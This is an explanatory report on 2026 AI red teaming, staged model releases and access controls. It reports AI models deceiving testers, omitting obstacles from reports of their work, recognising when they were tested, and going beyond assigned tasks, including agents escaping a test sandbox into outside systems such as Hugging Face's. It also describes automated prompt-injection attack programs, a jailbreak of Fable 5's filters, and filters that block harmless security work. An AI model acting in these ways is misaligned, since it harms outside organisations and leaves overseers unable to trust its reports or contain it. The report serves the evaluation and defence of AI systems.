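In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and didn't always disclose accurately what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe. The model was better at finishing difficult work, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's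 head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not identify them.

The decision shows that test results can stop a launch, but it is an imperfect counterexample to the six cases. The reports describe internal tests and don't mention an outside red team, and the main faults were in how the model behaved while working for an honest user. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it probably lost less by shelving an update than it would have by shelving its only product. It was also under scrutiny because its agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems.

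OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong while it kept refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents the new model as the result of nearly two months spent trying to establish stronger safeguards. Customers got an upgrade between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October date, so the cancellation worked much like a delay.

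GPT-6.2 still had a fault resembling the poor reporting for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. However, they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 is than GPT-6.1.

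OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had dropped, and adjusted what both models refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust.

### Insiders, experts and crowds

Employees can start testing early, see confidential details and tell outsiders where to look. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and have less reason to excuse its product's flaws. Feffer and colleagues worry that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while external teams might recommend it but have no power to enforce it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can have a large effect when managers are willing to act on them. Outsiders also have their own interests, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers who see a model early may gain an advantage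 in their research or business.

In the six exercises, experts and crowds seemed to find different things. Paid crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to concentrate on harms that were easy to produce. Some kept returning to one kind of harm because it worked. Specialists explored fewer subjects in more depth, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. But the specialists also had more time and often better access, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to their expertise. Feffer and colleagues think that giving a crowd open-ended instructions and ample resources could widen the range of findings, but none of the six exercises did this.

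Evidence on bounty hunters is even more limited. The closest results come from public contests, which also invite many strangers to attack a system, and which reward or record those who succeed. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge found a universal jailbreak, which earlier attackers had not managed, but they faced a less strict version of the filters, so the result doesn't establish that a bounty works better than a hired team.

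Like timed crowdwork, bounties probably lead people to look first where success is easy, because bounties pay only for successes. Many people may also report the same fault. A developer can counter this by limiting the reward to a particular kind of fault, such as a universal jailbreak for one subject. The developer still needs staff to sort the reports, and learns little about subjects nobody chose to attack.

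### People and automated attackers

FAR.AI's leaderboard contains a cleaner comparison between a person and a program because both built jailbreaks from the same components. On the two weaker models, the experienced red teamer's attacks worked far more often than random combinations, and neither approach broke the other two models. But random search is a weak form of automation because it doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones, and the result depends on one person's skill.

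Automation lets red teams run more tests. Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, a free tool the company built, to test more widely and estimate how often a fault occurs. PyRIT rewrites prompts, runs attacks over several turns and grades the answers. People still choose which risks matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product, and judge how a reply might affect someone in distress.

Automated grading limits what an attacking program can discover. Feffer and colleagues note that the programs they reviewed recognised offensive replies with classifiers trained on existing collections of text. Such a classifier tends to miss harms unlike those in its training data, even if the attacking program has produced them.

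### Large hauls of similar attacks

Developers also use successful attacks to retrain AI agents. They run an automated attacker against an agent, keep all the attacks that work and retrain the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated attacker that finds more prompt injections yields a safer agent.

RL-Hammer and PISmith are two published attack programs that learn by trial and error, with a reward for each success. In tests against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, PISmith hijacked the agent at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33% and collected 4,282. Against a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith collected only slightly more attacks than RL-Hammer (1,783 versus 1,671).

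He and colleagues retrained each model on each set of attacks in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. In imitation, it learned to copy what the original agent had done when there was no injection. They then attacked the retrained agents on 40 new tasks with three methods not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method worked on.

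| Model | Retraining | With RL-Hammer's attacks | With PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the defence based on the larger set of attacks left the agent easier to hijack. But two of those gaps amount to only one or two tasks, and chance would produce a gap as wide as 19 to 11 about one time in ten. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also points out that He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is decent evidence that a larger set of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but much weaker evidence that it makes the defence worse. It also compares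 two programs, so it can't show what happens when one program simply collects more attacks.

The likely explanation is that once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program satisfied its variety feature by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

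To check this, He and colleagues sorted the successful attacks by technique. A language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques explained a set of attacks the programs had never produced. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. A new program that earned an extra reward for unfamiliar techniques reached about 0.6. These results fit the explanation, though a language model's rating is an indirect measure of variety, and the test used only one family of unseen attacks.

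*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, describes a team that added more attacks to an agent's training. The added attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In research on jailbreaks, training sets of the same size gave better protection when they covered more techniques. A buyer who hears that a vendor tested its agent against thousands of attacks should therefore ask how many techniques those attacks represent.

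Imitation training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B finished from 40% to between 15% and 16%. This may explain part of its apparent resistance, since an agent that gives up early can't carry out an attacker's orders either. When He and colleagues combined their more varied attacks with a different retraining method, Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 62% to 65%. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model.

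### Reproducibility and "security theater"

A red team's search is hard to repeat. A second team might try other ideas, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the developer may have changed the model since. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software flaws are usually easier to reproduce and explain.

Of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, only three came with public examples of harmful behaviour, only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks, and none disclosed its complete cost. Teams may disagree about what counts as a fault. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that people consider unacceptable in any setting, such as leaked private data.

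Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published jailbreak can help an attacker, but developers can still disclose who tested the model and for how long. Nobody can repeat the search exactly, but anyone with access to the same version can replay a saved conversation and count how often the model fails. OpenAI's automated tests do roughly this. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks allow fair comparisons of known harms, while red teams look for harms that no benchmark covers yet.

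Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They think the public discussion of red teaming has done more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution. They still recommend using it alongside other evaluations.

The companies concede part of this. Ahmad and colleagues agree that red teaming is not a cure-all and write that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. Bullwinkel and colleagues reply to sceptics mainly with cases such as the FFmpeg repair, and argue that the realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive, since no system can be made perfectly safe. These replies answer the claim that red teaming achieves nothing, but they don't help an outsider who reads only that a company "conducted extensive red teaming".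 That outsider would need to know whether the company decided beforehand which results would delay the launch, and who had the authority to delay it.

A controlled trial would provide better evidence than more case histories. Neither Feffer and colleagues nor the OpenAI and Microsoft accounts report one that compares similar models with and without red teaming. A developer could make two copies of a model, have a team attack and repair only one, and then have new attackers test both without knowing which is which. Comparing the number of harmful answers and false refusals from each copy would show how red teaming had affected both. Using a small model and simulated tasks would avoid any risk to people outside the laboratory.

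He and colleagues tested retrained versions of Qwen3-4B on 40 tasks where simple attacks had succeeded against the unprotected model. The best attack on the retrained versions succeeded on between 5 and 19 of them. Choosing only tasks on which the unprotected model had already failed exaggerates the benefit of retraining. Programs generated the attacks, so the result provides little evidence about the value of a human team.

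### Tests that reached real organisations

Testing can itself cause harm when the system being tested can act on other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment. They compromised outside accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems, according to Digital Trends. In another case, mentioned by Rai, an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health database. Bloomberg says both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that test versions of their systems accessed other organisations' platforms.

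On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint reports. The company paused work with tools on its most capable models, and Bloomberg reports that it later resumed training without internet access.

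A firm that hires a contractor to test an agent should ask how the contractor will contain the agent. Telling the agent to stay inside the test is weak protection because it may ignore the instruction. The contractor should block outside connections at the network level, try to get through the block before the test starts, and use invented accounts with no working passwords for real services. Someone has to watch for alerts, including at night, and be able to stop the test at once.

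The contract should list the systems the testers may attack, because a client can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on those of its cloud provider or customers. It should also specify who warns an outside organisation if something goes wrong, who pays for any damage, and who keeps the logs. Much of this is unnecessary for a chatbot that only produces text, where the main concerns are the testers' exposure to disturbing material and the security of any jailbreaks they find.

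Good containment does not have to make a test less informative. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people later install. Mint notes that AISI ran these tests entirely in simulation, so it could observe the behaviour without attacking any real system.

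## Staged releases from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing weaker versions first. In 2026, several companies instead gave a full model to a few users first.

| Model | First stage | Wider release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smallest of four versions, 14 February 2019 | Largest version, 5 November 2019 | Nearly nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, 7 April 2026 | Fable 5, a public successor that blocks most cybersecurity work, 9 June | Nine weeks |
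| Claude Fable 5 | Public on 9 June, offline from 12 June | Public again on 1 July | 19 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers, 26 June | Public on 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September | Paying users, without advanced cyber functions | Days, as planned |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted group, 30 September | Withheld "for now" | Open |

A stage is useful if the developer learns something that changes its next decision, or if other people use the time to protect themselves.

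### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model that continues text. OpenAI withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. Anyone could download and keep these versions, so OpenAI could only use what it learned from one to decide whether to publish the next.

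OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) gives average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full 1.5-billion version. OpenAI became more inclined to publish the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, an early use of marginal risk in a release decision.

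Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. The company also found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI withheld its full version for another eleven weeks, during which anyone could download this similar model. OpenAI still saw no wave of misuse, which suggests that withholding the original for those weeks prevented little harm. The evidence is weak, because machine-written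 propaganda is easy to miss.

The partner studies influenced OpenAI's final decision, but they supported the release it was already working towards. None led OpenAI to cancel or change a version. The delay mainly gave researchers time to study the model and build detectors before the full version came out.

### Mythos Preview and the patching backlog

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to the model. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* lists Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation among the first members. Anthropic intended this first stage both to test Mythos and to protect people by having members fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

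Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, after a month, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic's update does not give the number of flaws the partners fixed in total.

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes both numbers for those scans. Coopersmith (2026) copied the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the figures on 2 November. The November figures cover flaws found by any Claude model, not only by Mythos Preview.

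| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, the total number of reports grew by about 21 a day, while the number of patches grew by about three a day.

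In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why there were so few patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before making a flaw public. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the fix. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also getting more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the reports from before 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches counted by then had gone to those 1,596 reports, 61% of the reports would still have had no known fix. The first reason, the 90-day period, cannot explain such a large gap. The remaining explanations are unnoticed fixes and overworked maintainers.

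Checking the reports takes time too. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

One maintainer's results were much worse than the firms' 94.2% would suggest. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He confirmed six as low severity. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer would not bother to fix, whereas Stenberg was judging whether each report described a security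 problem in his own program.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. Anthropic's total is 629 fixes, and part of the difference may be because Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until a waiting period ends. VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in this list as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump is better evidence of how well Anthropic sorts its reports.

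Companies that could fix their own code patched flaws faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already on general sale. Anthropic doesn't give the severity of these flaws, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having the staff and authority to change the code mattered more than access to the strongest model.

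Anthropic changed the programme in response to the backlog. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access, including power, water and healthcare providers, and that the company would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. In October, it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, although this leaves the checking to people who were already short of time.

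The August changes also let business customers have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches. Customers can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a customer can't steer the model towards an attack. Of the 2026 cases, Glasswing is the clearest example of a developer learning from a first stage and changing what it did next.

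### Fable 5: public, withdrawn and restored

On 9 June, a week after the Glasswing expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stricter safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic had written that it still lacked safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. It gave up much of the precision in Fable 5, whose filters block many harmless security requests along with the dangerous ones. In South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), an Anthropic manager explains that a student who asks for help finding flaws in a program, for example, gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

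Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

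The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this fault was too narrow to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

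Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's later tests, several weaker models identified the same flaws. Every model tested could also write the same demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If these tests were sound, the marginal risk of the bypass was close to zero.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside expert agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, and that the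 order would undermine the administration's aim of beating China in AI.

The order is defensible even if Stamos was right about this bypass. Only safeguards separate Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and an official who learns of one bypass cannot immediately tell whether it leads to a more serious one. A short suspension gives testers time to find out. But the government's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern, which made it harder to investigate. A ban based on nationality also fit the problem poorly, since an American could have used the same technique.

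Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The withdrawal therefore led to a new safeguard, but Anthropic says users could get what it blocks from many other models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its July tests, but those tests don't show whether the new filter made a difference.

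The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can obtain it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the framework. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. A scale like this could make a future withdrawal easier to justify or contest, provided someone other than the model's developer does the scoring.

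### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted to test whether its safeguards limited misuse without disrupting legitimate users' work. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not reached the Critical level for cyber risk, the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI still chose a phased release because tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

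Two weeks later, OpenAI widened the preview worldwide and set the public launch for 9 July, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9* reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s powerful new model to launch publicly on July 9*, citing Axios, adds that the US Department of Commerce had approved the launch after more government testing. It mentions no faults found in the tests and no changes to the models. OpenAI had planned from the start to release them within weeks, so on this evidence the first stage only delayed the launch. OpenAI may have adjusted its filters without announcing it, but the preview's roughly 20 trusted customers were more likely to run into false refusals than to attempt an attack.

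OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's functions for longer than the model itself. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI released it to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. The evidence that changed a decision in this case came from tests before the release. A first stage of a few days is too short to reveal much beyond frequent errors.

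Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Gray Swan later included Argon in its prompt injection results, so some outsiders have been able to test it. A restriction like this is part of a staged release only if the developer widens access once it has the evidence it was waiting for. Otherwise it is a permanent access control. Users can judge which it is only if the developer states its conditions for a wider release.

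### How much time a delay can buy

Defenders' head start, called the adaptation buffer, lasts at most until the developer releases the dangerous capability to everyone or somebody else publishes an equivalent model, whichever happens first. If the developer restricts access for D months and open-weight models catch up after L months, the buffer lasts at most D or L months, whichever is shorter.

Recent measurements put L, the time until an equivalent model appears, at about four months for general ability and four to seven months for cyber tasks. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 used only a small part of that time. OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nearly nine months, but an equivalent model appeared after six.

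A buffer of four to seven months from Mythos Preview's April launch would end between early August and early November 2026. On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch.

Users also need time to install a patch, so Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw. It reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this average excludes flaws that were still unpatched. Even at that speed, about two months pass between a report and the end of the update period. A four-month buffer would have covered this only for reports sent by early June, and by 22 May Anthropic had sent less than a third of the November total. A seven-month buffer would have covered reports sent until early September.

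These dates are rough because L is an average, and a particular capability may spread faster or slower. Keeping a model restricted may lengthen L a little, since some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. An open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview on a test might also be too expensive for many attackers to run.

Other closed models can shorten the buffer if their safeguards fail. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing test. The calculation also assumes that restricted access stays restricted, but unauthorised users gained access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

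### Disputes over restricted releases

None of these cases shows how much harm would have occurred without the restrictions. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, doubts that the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic had implied. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't show whether the programme worked or was unnecessary. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar flaws that maintainers fixed early and late, especially if they looked for attacks that began only after the details became public.

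Restricted releases also leave out most defenders. By June about 200 organisations had access through Glasswing, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, at most about one in a thousand had access. Others can still benefit when organisations with access repair shared software. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital benefits if it installs the repaired software, but flaws in a program that only the hospital uses would remain. Scanning products that return findings without giving direct access to the model could help there, if the hospital can afford them and has staff to act on the results.

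OpenAI made a similar complaint about GPT-5.6. It wrote that government-run access keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. It accepted the preview because it considered this the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reports.

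It is unclear how far the government chose OpenAI's partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, while the Los Angeles Times described the customers as approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI did not name the partners at the time, so outsiders could not check whether they included the organisations most exposed to attack.

US officials reply that early access lets them identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model spreads. They may also know about attackers' plans that a company cannot see. A June executive order sets up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical grounds. The administration was already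 in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI when it ordered the Fable 5 restrictions. Without published criteria, outsiders can't rule out that the dispute influenced the restrictions, although the timing doesn't show that it did.

Withholding a model can also be good publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust figures it would not document. The publicity also had a political downside. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had alarmed officials in April by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon, though he granted that the warning had some truth.

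Anthropic replies that publishing the details too early would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a hash, a code calculated from the text, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the finding has not been rewritten. The hashes address part of Schneier's complaint about missing evidence, but they do not show whether Mythos Preview is better than other models. Testing that would require running the models on the same software with the same budget and comparing what they find.

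## How access controls hold up in use

An access control can fail even when it keeps out everyone without permission. An approved user can lend out an account or misuse the model, and a company can restrict one way into a model while leaving another open.

### Hosting and the LLaMA leak

Most access controls depend on the provider keeping the weights on its own servers. As a compromise, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models it announced in February 2023, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download a copy.

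Meta vetted the recipients of the weights but could not control what they did next, so one recipient who was careless or unwilling to keep them private was enough to undo the restriction. The leak is poor evidence about harm, partly because Meta let the public download a stronger successor, Llama 2, in July 2023.

### Vetted access for security work

Security specialists often need help that would also be useful to a criminal, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore restrict this help for most users and loosen the restrictions for people whose identity and work they have checked.

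OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes automated identity checks for individuals and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. The programme later became part of Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier for more sensitive work. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The announcement doesn't report how many applicants OpenAI rejected or how many approved users misused the models.

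OpenAI has published figures on how often the models in its access tiers comply with security requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of requests, and the Blue version with 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the Red tier, complied with 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model. TechRadar couldn't verify the figures. It describes the requests as typical defensive work, but they were probably riskier, because a model that refused 98% of such work would be useless to the defenders for whom OpenAI recommends Blue.

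Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and investigating break-ins. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier.

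Anthropic compared the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
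| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards and 68% of the time with Red Team Access. The filters therefore gave no measurable protection against an approved red team on the tasks tested, although Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. Protection at that level depends mainly on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

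Defense Access stopped most of the attacks, but with an 8% success rate per try, ten independent tries would succeed at least once 57% of the time if every task were equally hard. The test doesn't show how often the filters blocked the legitimate defensive work that the tier was created for.

### What the programmes have achieved

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. The count comes from only 33 reports by some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways, and Anthropic thinks the true number is higher. The count measures how much approved users accomplished, but it doesn't measure whether anyone misused their access. The benefit of finding flaws also depends on repairs, which have lagged far behind. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

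There is much less evidence on whether the vetting keeps out the wrong people. Anthropic asks applicants for proof of identity, a description of their security work and a statement of the security controls they have in place. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons for rejecting organisations but not the number rejected. In AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, a researcher describes being blocked by Claude one morning and getting approval that afternoon. This shows that verification can be quick for an honest applicant, though a dishonest one might have been approved just as quickly.

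A provider could test its vetting by having people apply on behalf of invented companies and counting how many it admits. It could also publish how often it withdraws access and why. But a low withdrawal rate could mean either that approved users behave well or that nobody notices when they misuse the system.

### Mythos Preview and a contractor's credentials

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group from a private Discord channel began using it without permission. They relied partly on the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The group told Bloomberg that it wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, according to Business Today.

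Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that its own systems were affected. The group had been using Mythos regularly and showed proof to Bloomberg. Anthropic may have noticed before the press did, but its monitoring hadn't kept the group out. Filters designed to catch cyberattacks are also less likely to flag harmless requests, so people who only build websites may be harder to spot than people who attack a bank.

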